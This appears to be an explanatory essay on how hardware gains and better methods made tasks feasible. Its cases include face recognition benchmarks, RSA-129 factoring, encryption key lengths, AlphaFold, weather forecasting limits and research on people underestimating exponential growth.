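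A system also has to find the face in a picture before recognizing it. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones introduced a detector that could do this in real time. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes it as a critical breakthrough. The detector looks for simple patterns, such as a dark band across the eyes above lighter cheeks, by comparing the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Adding up a rectangle of 20 by 20 points normally takes about 400 additions, but if the program first makes a table of running totals for the whole image, it needs only four entries for a rectangle of any size. A learning procedure selects the most useful patterns from examples of faces and other images. The detector cannot tell whose face it has found, but it finds faces with little computation.

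### Codes learned from photographs

A convolutional neural network applies small filters at every position in an image and combines their results over many layers. Using the same filters everywhere builds in the assumption about position that Brooks described. Training adjusts the filters, so nobody has to decide which parts of a face to measure.

Facebook's DeepFace (2014) learned from 4 million photographs of 4,000 people to judge whether two pictures show the same person. Google's FaceNet (2015) turned each face into a code, in its preferred version 128 numbers long, so that the distance between two codes measures how different the faces are. It trained on three photographs at a time, where a and p show one person and n shows somebody else. The training adjusts the network until

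**distance(a, p)² + m < distance(a, n)²,**

where m is a safety margin. If one of the pictures shows a turned head or a new beard, the network learns to give it nearly the same code as the others. This deals directly with the variability that Bledsoe described. The eigenface calculation could not do so because it never used the names of the people in the training photographs.

Both systems came close to human performance on public tests. The best-known test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has about 13,000 photographs from the web, and programs have to classify pairs of them as the same person or different people. Searching a large collection is much harder. A system that wrongly accepts one pair in 1,000 would produce about 12,400 false matches in a search of 12.4 million faces.

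Current systems often represent each face as a code of 512 numbers and train on much larger collections. Many train the network to name the person in each photograph and add a margin that pushes one person's codes closer together than naming alone requires. Kim and colleagues report that researchers have published more on such training formulas than on any other advance in the field.

### What NIST measures

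The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition independently since around 2000. Developers submit finished programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers never see. In an identification test, the program compares a new photograph with a gallery of stored ones. If the person is in the gallery but is not the program's top candidate, the search counts as a rank-one miss.

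That measure suits an investigator who will look at the candidates. If a system has to act without such a check, its operator sets a threshold and ignores weaker matches. NIST typically chooses the threshold so that one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery produces a false match. A correct candidate below the threshold also counts as a miss.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) provides the most reliable comparison over time. It repeats a 2013 test exactly, using the same gallery of photos of 1.6 million people, mostly police mugshots. The table gives its results alongside the gains that MIT Technology Review's *Better Face-Recognition Software* reports for earlier tests.

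| Period | Change in error | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2002 | about 10 times lower | 2.1 years |
| 2002 to 2006 | about 10 times lower | 1.2 years |
| 2010 to 2013, best developer | about 30% lower | 6 years |
| 2010 to 2013, other active developers | about 10% lower | 20 years |
| October 2013 to June 2018, rank-one misses | 4.1% to 0.23% | 1.1 years |
| October 2013 to June 2018, misses with the strict threshold | 9.7% to 1.6% | 1.8 years |

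Better cameras and sensors, as well as better programs, contributed to the hundredfold gain from 1995 to 2006. NIST's Jonathon Phillips attributed much of the progress since 2002 to high-resolution photographs and to methods that use three-dimensional scans. *Biometric Face Recognition* (Phillips, Givens and colleagues, 2013) gives a steadier rate for high-quality frontal images, with errors halving every two years.

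Progress after 2018 is harder to measure. Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13% for border photographs compared with 12.4 million visa photographs. The most accurate program in 2018 had a rank-one miss rate of 0.45% on 12 million mugshots, which Grother and colleagues corrected to 0.27%. Compared directly, these figures imply a halving time of four to seven years, but the photographs differ and the error definitions may too. NIST (2021) also removed unsuitable images from its mugshot sets, such as tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, which lowered the miss rates of all programs.

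The newest results are from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that its program had come first on the gallery of 12 million mugshots. The company also reported over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry had made. Both claims come from the supplier itself, and the announcement gives no error rates. The 40% figure compares the program only with the company's own earlier entry, so the best result in the field may have improved less.

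### Did accuracy outrun hardware?

If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 1.7 years, it grew about sevenfold from October 2013 to June 2018. Rank-one misses fell 18-fold in the same period. If halving the misses took 90 times as much compute each time, as halving the avoidable loss of language models does, an 18-fold reduction with an unchanged method would have taken over 100 million times as much compute.

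Between 2010 and 2013, the amount of computing a dollar could buy roughly tripled, yet most developers reduced their errors by only about 10%, so their methods gained little from faster machines. Grother and colleagues attribute the later jump in accuracy to developers replacing those methods with convolutional networks.

But developers could not have made the switch without fast hardware. Grother and colleagues call graphics processors indispensable for training these networks, although the finished programs don't need them. In 2018 the programs took between 50 milliseconds and a second to produce a face code on one core of an ordinary server processor. LeCun's digit reader of 1989 was a convolutional network, so the basic design was about 25 years old when it transformed face recognition. Accuracy improved faster than hardware after 2013 partly because the new method could use decades of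 hardware progress that older methods had not used.

Other inputs also became available. The National Institute of Justice's *History of NIJ Support for Face Recognition Technology* (2020) lists seven causes of progress given by Anil Jain, a face recognition researcher and co-author of the 2025 survey. They include graphics processors, convolutional networks, photographs from social media, thousands of low-paid workers who labelled faces, government funding and NIST's tests.

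### The cost of one search

To compare a 512-number code with 12.4 million others, a program multiplies the codes number by number and adds up the results. This takes 512 × 12.4 million, or about 6.3 billion, multiplications. Making one code with a common network described by Kim and colleagues takes 12.6 billion operations. An Nvidia 3090, a graphics card for home computers, can make over 1,400 codes a second, which is about 18 trillion operations a second.

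The last row of the table is for training on 42 million photographs, assuming 20 passes through the collection and three times as much work per photograph as making a code takes.

| Step | Operations | 1 MIPS machine | Nvidia 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one code with 12.4 million | 6.3 billion | 1.8 hours | under 1 millisecond |
| Make one code | 12.6 billion | 3.5 hours | under 1 millisecond |
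| Make codes for the whole gallery | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5,000 years | 2.5 hours |
| Train the network | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 million years | 3 weeks |

These times cover only the arithmetic. On a modern chip, reading the codes from memory takes longer than comparing them, and the 1 MIPS machine would need about 13 gigabytes of storage, even at one kilobyte per code. ROC (2025), an American supplier, says its program searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds in NIST's test.

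Searching was therefore not the main obstacle. Given a trained network and a finished set of codes, a workstation from the late 1980s could have identified one person in an afternoon, which is the kind of demonstration McCarthy asked for. Many machines could also have shared the job of making the gallery's codes.

Learning the code was the real difficulty. Training on only half a million photographs would have taken the 1 MIPS machine about 12,000 years, or 200 years for a network that needed 60 times less work. Moravec's argument that slow machines prevent people from finding methods is strong here, because nobody could have tried such training even once. But a machine a million times faster would not have helped the designers of eigenfaces much unless they had also changed their method and found far more photographs.

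Brute-force search became practical partly because larger galleries cause few extra misses. For the most accurate program of 2018, the rank-one miss rate rose from 0.27% with 640,000 people to 0.45% with 12 million. It grew roughly in proportion to N^0.17, where N is the number of people. If this trend continued to 1.4 billion people, roughly the number in India's national identity system, the rate would be about 1%.

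### Photographs and their labels

Turk and Pentland took their 2,500 pictures under controlled conditions. Later researchers collected theirs from the web, where people had uploaded billions of photographs of themselves and others. CASIA-WebFace, from 2014, has half a million images of 10,000 people, and WebFace42M, from 2021, has 42 million images of 2 million people.

Kim and colleagues compare the best published programs by the photographs they were trained on. On a demanding test that allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the best program trained on CASIA-WebFace missed 10.2% of true matches. The best program trained on 4.2 million photographs missed 2.5%, and the best trained on 42 million missed 2.0%. The programs also differ in their methods, so the training photographs don't account for all of the first drop. The last tenfold increase in photographs removed only a fifth of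 the remaining misses.

A photograph is useful for this training only if the developer knows which other pictures show the same person. For the largest collections, programs do most of this labelling by grouping similar faces. For WebFace, researchers trained a network on imperfect labels, used it to correct them, and repeated the process. Computing power can thus replace some human labelling, although mistakes remain. It does not give developers permission to use the pictures. Two widely used collections, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, were withdrawn by their creators because the people shown had not consented.

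Researchers have also tried training on artificial faces. In 2021 a network trained only on such images averaged 74.8% on five standard tests, compared with 94.8% for one trained on a similar number of real photographs. By 2025 a newer generator had raised the average for artificial faces to 92.0%. The generators learn from real faces, however, so they can supplement real photographs but not replace them.

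### Where errors remain high

The low miss rates apply to uses where a person checks the candidates. In 2018 Microsoft's program failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches for people in the gallery of 12 million, but it missed 15.8% when NIST allowed only one false match in 1,000 searches. The best program under that rule missed 10.7%. The rule is severe because each search makes 12 million comparisons, so only about one comparison in 12 billion may produce a false match.

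Programs also miss more people when the stored photograph is older. Grother and colleagues searched for people whose stored photograph was up to 18 years old. Microsoft's miss rate rose from 0.32% after two years to 1.6% after 18, and a weaker program's rose from 2.1% to 15.4%. When one identical twin was in the gallery and the researchers searched for the other, all five programs tested returned the wrong twin almost every time. They also confused fraternal twins of the same sex. According to a researcher quoted by MIT Technology Review, close-up pictures of skin texture can distinguish identical twins, but that requires a better camera.

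Error rates also differ between groups of people. The 2006 government overview reports that age and sex significantly affected results in NIST's 2002 test. A 2019 NIST study found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces much more often than white ones. IDEMIA Public Security says its latest program is in the top tier for fairness in false matches, again without giving rates.

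Photographs taken without the subject's cooperation are the hardest to match. Popular Science's *The End Of Anonymity* describes a police force near Philadelphia that gained access to Pennsylvania's face-matching system in 2007 and routinely got no useful results from such pictures. Modern programs do better but still fail often. On a test with surveillance video, the best program that Kim and colleagues list ranked the right person first in 73% of cases, from a gallery of only 202 people. When they added 10,000 strangers to that gallery in a separate experiment, the success rate fell from 62% to 48%.

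On TinyFace, a collection of faces cut from pictures of crowds, the best programs rank the right person first about 76% of the time. The average image is 20 by 16 pixels, so it lacks much of the detail that distinguishes faces. Kim and colleagues note that programs then have to rely on cues such as a beard or hair colour, which many people share.

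## Problems that faster computers do not solve

Whether faster computers make a task feasible depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the task. Suppose one task of size n takes n³ steps and another takes 2ⁿ. A computer a million times as fast can handle a first task 100 times as large in the same time, because 100³ is a million. For the second task, it can add only about 20 to the size, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

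| Steps the computer can take | Largest n if the task takes n³ steps | Largest n if it takes 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10,000 | about 40 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | about 60 |
| 10²⁴ | 100 million | about 80 |

If computing power doubles every two years, getting from the first row to the last takes about 80 years. In the right-hand column, the work doubles each time n rises by one, so n rises by one every two years.

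Computer scientists call a task polynomial if the number of steps grows as a fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. They usually treat polynomial tasks as feasible and exponential ones as infeasible, but this is a rough guide. If a task takes n¹⁰ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle an n only about four times larger in the same time. If it takes 2^(n/100) steps, the same gain in speed adds about 2,000 to the largest n the computer can handle. For many important problems, every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases, though nobody has proved that a faster method doesn't exist.

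### Lighthill's combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, whether AI research deserved its funding. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) singled out researchers' failure to recognise the "combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of the field's disappointments. As a program has more facts or moves to consider, the number of ways to combine them grows explosively.

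Lighthill's clearest case was programs that prove theorems. If ten rules apply at every step, a ten-step proof is one of 10 billion possible sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. He wrote that this explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". His report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. Researchers in Edinburgh had been pressing for a DEC10, a computer in the same family as the PDP-10, which Moravec soon afterwards called a million times too weak.

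Lighthill was right about programs that search through combinations of general rules with little guidance. He also reported a common view that nobody would build a general system that could learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and nobody did.

Lighthill was wrong about several tasks. He thought that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach", yet LeCun's network read handwritten digits in 1989. He also thought programs could learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary, such as the ten digits. He wrongly assumed that a program must either try the combinations or get its knowledge from people who write it down. A neural network learns from examples instead, and training it takes work roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of examples. Because this growth is polynomial, faster machines help a great deal.

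McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They usually used the word "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. Chess programs, for example, depended even more on choosing which moves to examine than on judging the resulting positions.

In a game with ten possible moves at every turn, alpha-beta search can cut a search six moves deep from a million evaluations to about 2,000 if the program tries the best moves first. The work still grows exponentially with depth, but the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

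Lighthill doubted that a computer's speed would decide chess games against good players, because chess has far too many positions. McCarthy also thought that master-level play would need other abilities besides better search, including recognising patterns of play. Deep Blue later beat the world champion mainly by searching more. The number of positions had made progress slow and expensive but had not stopped it, because a program only has to look further ahead than its opponent.

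Practical problems are also often much easier than the worst case. In 2006 a team led by William Cook found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest possible. The number of possible tours has more than 380,000 digits, but the team's program could rule out vast groups of them at once. Satisfiability solvers likewise handle many industrial formulas that would be infeasible to solve if every extra variable doubled the work.

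### RSA-129

A task judged infeasible can become feasible when somebody finds a better method. RSA, an encryption system from 1977, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In August 1977, the columnist Martin Gardner published a message in Scientific American that RSA's three inventors had encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. They offered $100 for the solution, and one of them, Adi Shamir, recalled their confidence that "the message will never be recovered".

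Rivest, another of the inventors, estimated that factoring a slightly smaller number, with 125 digits, would take at least 40 quadrillion years. He assumed a machine that took a billionth of a second to multiply two numbers of that size and find the remainder after dividing the product by another. Atkins, Graff and colleagues, in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, suspect that he miscounted the zeros. The fastest method with a published analysis needed at most 1.3 × 10³² multiplications, which would take 4 quadrillion years on that machine. Rivest couldn't remember how he had reached his figure.

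Atkins and colleagues factored RSA-129 in April 1994 using the quadratic sieve. To factor a number r, this method looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by r. Then r divides (x − y)(x + y), and about half the time a different prime factor of r divides each bracket. For example, 10² and 3² both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 91. The brackets are 10 − 3 = 7 and 10 + 3 = 13, and 7 × 13 = 91.

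For a number as large as RSA-129, the method builds x and y from millions of partial results, which many computers can look for independently. About 600 volunteers used more than 1,600 machines to collect 8.4 million partial results in less than 220 days. A parallel computer then took 45 hours to find the right combinations.

The whole job took roughly 5,000 MIPS-years, so a 1 MIPS computer would have needed 5,000 years. The imaginary machine in Rivest's estimate corresponds to about 3 million MIPS, so with the older method a 1 MIPS computer would have taken about 1.2 × 10²² years, even after correcting the miscount. The difference between that figure and 220 days breaks down as follows.

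| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 | 82% |
| More machines | 1,600 | 11 | 14% |
| Faster machines | about 5 | 2 | 3% |

These shares are approximate. Sieving depends more on memory than on processor speed, and Atkins and colleagues' estimates ranged from 1,700 to almost 6,000 MIPS-years, depending on which computer they based them on. Cheaper hardware also helps explain the number of machines. At the mid-1970s price of about $1 million for 1 MIPS, the volunteers' effective computing power would have cost some $8 billion.

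The share of better methods also depends on the date of the baseline. In 1978 the inventors of RSA published a much lower estimate, based on a newer method by Richard Schroeppel that takes about

**exp(√(ln n × ln ln n))**

operations to factor n. For RSA-129 this is about 7 × 10¹⁷, or 23 years on Rivest's imaginary machine. The formula is crude and leaves out the final step, but it suggests that more than 45 of the 61 doublings were available within a year of the first estimate. Readers of the 1977 column who trusted the figure of 40 quadrillion years were relying on a method that was already close to obsolete.

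Factoring numbers of this size has since become routine. In 2015 the same job took about a day and $30 of rented computing.

### A puzzle with a fixed number of steps

Rivest's time-lock puzzle of 1999, which Fabrot solved in 2019, came out much closer to its forecast. The solver starts with 2 and squares it about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder on division by a number n. The Register (2019) gives a small example with n = 253 and ten squarings, which produce

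**4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.**

The third value is 3 because 16² is 256, which is 3 more than 253.

Rivest could check the answer without doing this work because he knew the two primes whose product is n, which are 11 and 23 in the example. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 steps. Ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, which leaves the same remainder as 2¹⁴⁴, because 1,024 is 144 more than four times 220. Since 144 = 128 + 16, he can multiply the seventh value in the list by the fourth to get 36 × 9 = 324, which leaves a remainder of 71 when divided by 253. In the real puzzle, the shortcut replaces 80 trillion squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

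A solver who factored n could use the shortcut too, but n has more than 600 digits. Rivest had therefore fixed the number of steps for everyone else, and only the speed of each step could change. When the solution came, MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* quoted him as saying that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", although each squaring had become faster than he had predicted. Rivest said in a talk that his 35-year target was right to within a factor of two. His factoring estimate was off by a factor of more than a billion billion, because the number of steps needed for factoring fell sharply.

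Rivest set a new puzzle in 2019. According to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), it requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as the first puzzle, and the numbers are 50% longer. The special chip that finished the first puzzle in two months would need 150 years for this one, even if the longer numbers did not slow it down. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, the solution should take at least 15 years. To finish in 15 years, a solver would have to average ten times the chip's speed.

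### How long a key must be

People who choose encryption keys want breaking them to stay infeasible as hardware improves. An ordinary secret key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and an attacker who tries them one by one finds the key halfway through, on average. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, which cancels one doubling of computing power, and adds very little work for the user. AES, the standard cipher, takes about 40% more work with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit key, but there are 2¹²⁸ times as many possible keys.

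Its predecessor, DES, had a key of only 56 bits when it appeared in 1977, short enough for later hardware to find by trying the possible keys. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, report that in 1997 a search over the internet found a DES key in about four months. A year later, engineers built a machine for $130,000 that took an average of 112 hours to find a key.

Lenstra and Verheul calculate how long a key must be in a later year. In slides also called *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. He takes DES as adequate for commercial use until 1982. An equally safe key in year y therefore needs

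**56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10) bits.**

This is an increase of about three-quarters of a bit a year. The formula gives 90 bits for 2026, and it doesn't reach 128 until about 2076 or 256 until the 2240s. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists three official minimums, all above 90 bits: 112 from the US standards institute for the years to 2030, 128 from Germany's information security agency, and 256 from the US National Security Agency.

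*Universal security*, by Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé, expresses the same margins as energy. Factoring a 768-bit RSA number in 2009 took about a year on 2,000 processor cores, and enough energy to bring two Olympic swimming pools to the boil. At the same efficiency, breaking a 128-bit key would take enough energy to boil all the water on Earth 16,000 times.

Hardware will become more efficient, but physics limits how far this can go. Even if a machine erased only one bit for each key it tried, and used the least energy that Landauer's principle allows, an average search for a 256-bit key would take more energy than a trillion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes.

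RSA keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys, because factoring methods are far faster than trying every divisor. Lenstra and colleagues estimate that factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 1,200 times as much work as factoring a 768-bit one, and that a 2,048-bit number takes a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one. That makes 2,048-bit RSA about as strong as an ordinary 106-bit key.

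A longer key reliably protects against faster machines but not against new methods of attack. Lenstra and Verheul warn that "a single bright idea" could weaken or destroy a system, as happened in the 1980s to the once popular knapsack ciphers. A sufficiently large quantum computer would also break RSA, since it could run a factoring method whose running time grows only polynomially with key length.

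### Shapes that nobody counted

Sometimes a calculation that looks infeasible turns out to be unnecessary. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a protein made of 150 amino acids could take about 10³⁰⁰ different shapes. For a computer to examine all of them in the time it now takes to examine one, its speed would have to double about 1,000 times, which would take 2,000 years at the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years. Real proteins often fold within seconds, so Levinthal concluded that they don't fold by trying shapes at random.

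AlphaFold 2, a program by the company DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting the shape of single proteins in 2020, without going through the possible shapes one by one. It starts by looking up related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so the two tend to change together across species. The program uses a neural network to estimate from such patterns which parts of the protein lie close to each other, and to turn the estimates into positions in space. It then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. In a blind test against newly measured structures, its median score was 92.4 out of 100.

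Training AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 processor cores of Google's AI chips, a modest amount of computing by the standards of 2020. The data took far longer to gather, since the network learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over some five decades. It also needs related proteins to compare, and it does worse when few are known. Levinthal's search remains as impossible as it was in 1969. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, which is mostly what biologists wanted, without working out how the protein folds.

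### Weather beyond two weeks

Some tasks lack information that no calculation on the available measurements can supply. In weather forecasting, small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season. If an initial error e doubles every T days and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, the forecast is useful for

**T × log₂(E/e) days.**

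If the errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half and start at a hundredth of the size that makes the forecast useless, the forecast lasts ten days. Making the initial measurements ten times as accurate adds five days. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues also expected such an improvement to add at most five days.

Measuring the weather in ever finer detail probably extends forecasts by less and less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors on small scales double much faster than errors on large ones. An error the size of a thunderstorm can double within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. Most meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

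More computing power can still help forecasters get closer to the limit. They use large amounts of it to combine satellite and ground measurements into a better estimate of the present weather, and to run each forecast enough times to give probabilities. It also lets them train neural networks on decades of past weather. In 2025 Europe's main forecasting centre began to run such a model every day alongside its physics-based one.

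Work with neural networks has also raised doubts about the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts until a neural model reproduced the weather that followed, and the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Making the adjustments required knowing the later weather, so forecasters could not use this method to predict next month's. But if the result holds up, better starting conditions could extend forecasts further than meteorologists had thought.

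### Cars and robots

Lighthill cited automatic landing as a success of ordinary engineering, because a British system already landed aircraft more safely than pilots did. McCarthy answered that radio signals gave the system the aircraft's exact position, and that somebody had guaranteed a clear runway. He argued that AI would be needed to land on a dirt strip with cows and potholes, or to drive a car in ordinary surroundings, which he considered harder still.

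Driverless cars now carry passengers. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel in a few American cities. The cars' computers are fast enough to react to traffic, but dangerous situations are so rare that developers get little experience of them.

Somewhat more than one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads. If a fleet's death rate were exactly one per 100 million miles, its chance of driving m million miles without a death would be e^(−m/100). This chance falls below 5% at 300 million miles, so a developer's cars would have to drive about that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years, which the developer could shorten by adding cars but not by using faster processors.

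Robots that handle objects have little data to learn from. The web holds trillions of words and billions of photographs that people made for other purposes, but hardly any records of the forces and motor commands needed to fold a shirt. To collect such records, people usually have to guide a robot through each movement. In 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled their recordings of about a million movements, from 22 types of robot. By comparison, Google trained its translation system on 2 trillion tokens of text in 2007.

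Simulation is the best reason to expect help from computing power. In 2021, researchers in Zurich and at Nvidia simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single GPU. The robots learned to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes, and the resulting program then worked on a real robot. Walking suits this approach because standard equations describe stiff legs on hard ground well. Cloth, cables and food are harder to simulate accurately, and a simulated street contains only the kinds of behaviour that its designers recorded or thought of. In both cases, developers need real-world measurements to check whether the simulation is right.

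### Experiments that take real time

Cells take about a day to divide, and a drug trial that measures the effect of a year's treatment takes at least a year. If computing accounts for a share f of a project's total time, and computers become s times as fast, the whole project becomes

**1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

times as fast. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, of which two are spent on calculations. Computers a hundred times as fast shorten this to just over eight years, and infinitely fast ones to eight.

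Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. In 2025 researchers published the results of a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Faster computers would not have shortened those 12 weeks, and larger trials still had to follow.

Better calculations can still reduce the number of experiments, even if they don't shorten each one. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need five candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. Computers can also help researchers decide which experiments to run at the same time.

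Occasionally a calculation can replace an experiment. Measuring a protein's structure in a laboratory often took months or years. AlphaFold can now predict many structures in minutes or hours because it was trained on the many that laboratories had already measured. Drug developers have no comparable set of records on how thousands of different molecules affect patients over several years, and each new record would take several years to produce.

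## Why people underestimate exponential growth

The popular explanation of why infeasible tasks became routine includes the claim that people cannot imagine how powerful a machine becomes if its power keeps doubling. In experiments on number series, interest rates and epidemics, psychologists and economists have found that people greatly underestimate exponential growth. But none of these experiments tested predictions about what computers would be able to do, and experts who make such predictions may go wrong for other reasons.

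### Extrapolating a series

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias. They showed people an index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants estimated less than half of that.

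If the index grows as e^(bx), where x is the year and b the growth rate, each year multiplies it by e^b. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that most people extrapolated as if each year multiplied it by

**c · e^(s·b).**

Here s is the share of the true growth rate that a person takes into account, and c is the person's general willingness to name large numbers, regardless of how fast the series grows. Timmers and Wagenaar reported in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that s was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and only 0.04 for those who saw graphs. With s = 0.20 and c = 1, a person expects the index to grow by 22% a year instead of 172%, and predicts a value of about 400 instead of 22,000.

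If people judged computing power the same way, they would mistake a doubling every two years for a doubling every ten. They would expect machines to be four times as fast after 20 years, when the true factor is about a thousand. But these experiments measured quick intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, for example, gave students 30 seconds per problem and told them not to apply formal rules.

Seeing more data did not help people extrapolate exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven values from the same stretch of a curve. Students who saw seven values gave answers about a third as large as those of students who saw three. The researchers suspected that people look at the first few differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the values are closer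 together. If so, someone who follows computers year by year may find the growth less impressive than someone who looks once a decade.

Psychologists disagree about how people estimate exponential growth. Jones proposed that they fit a simple polynomial, a curve built from powers such as x² and x³, rather than an exponential with too low a growth rate. If so, the students should have given higher answers when shown more values, but Wagenaar and Timmers found that they gave lower ones. Jones later argued that his model explained another psychologist's data better. Both sides accept that people underestimate the growth.

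### Between simple and compound growth

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the bias with a single number, α, which measures how accurately a person sees compounding. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at rate i for T periods, the person expects it to reach

**(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) · i · T.**

When α = 1, the second term vanishes and the formula gives correct compound growth. When α = 0, it becomes 1 + iT, so the person adds the same amount each period and ignores growth on earlier growth.

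The table shows a quantity that grows 40% a year, and so doubles about every two years, as in Moore's law. The middle column uses α = 0.53, the median that Levy and Tasoff measured.

| Years | Fully biased (α = 0) | Median person (α = 0.53) | Unbiased (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.7 | 29 |
| 20 | 9 | 51 | 837 |

All three people agree about the first year, and for five years their errors are modest. After 20 years, a calculation that once took 837 days takes one day, but the fully biased person expects it to take three months. The median person would expect this 837-fold gain to take 35 years instead of 20, and the fully biased person would expect it to take about 2,090 years.

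Levy and Tasoff measured α in 569 people from a panel chosen to represent the US population. Participants answered ten questions, such as what $100 becomes if it grows by 10% in each of 20 periods. The answer is $673, but ignoring compounding gives $300. Participants earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer, had a week to finish and could use any tools they liked. A third had an α of exactly zero, and only 4% were fully accurate. About three-quarters gave the right answer when the money grew for just one period, so most understood what an interest rate is.

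This is stronger evidence than the experiments on number series, because the participants had time, money at stake and a stated rate of growth, so they had no reason to wonder whether the growth would continue. Education made no difference to α, but using an online calculator apparently did. The 6% who reported using one had a median α of 0.96, although they may also be more careful in general.

The bias also correlates with how much households borrow and save. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people what they would repay in total for a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. A total of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35%, because the borrower pays off part of the debt each month and so owes only about half of the $1,000 on average. Someone who overlooks this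 might answer 20%. About 98% of respondents underestimated the rate. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones.

Levy and Tasoff found a similar pattern among the 296 participants whose finances they knew. Those with an α of 1 had 55 to 90% more savings than those with an α of 0 and the same income, age and education. Neither result shows that the bias caused the difference, since people who save may learn about compounding by watching their savings grow. Levy and Tasoff also point out that the older surveys relied on a single unpaid question that required several steps of arithmetic.

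### What reduces the bias

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of COVID-19 cases on each of five recent days in March 2020. On average, their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. People can evidently misjudge exponential growth even when it has already happened and was in the news every day, although some of these participants may not have followed the numbers.

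The most useful way to correct people's judgments about computing is to state growth as a doubling time. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which about 115 people received daily growth rates and about 111 received doubling times. Both groups started from 974 cases and estimated the number 30 days later.

| Growth as described to participants | Share biased | Median answer | Correct answer |
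|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

People usually state Moore's law as a doubling time, so anyone who knows it already has the more helpful description. The last row of the table covers ten doublings, the same number as 20 years of Moore's law. The median answer was about two doublings too low when growth was described as a doubling time, and six too low when it was described as 26% a day. If people made the same errors about computers, they would expect year 20 to bring the machines that really arrive in year 16 with the first description, or year 8 with the second. Nobody has shown that the errors carry over from epidemics to computers, but the comparison suggests that knowing Moore's law removes much of the bias.

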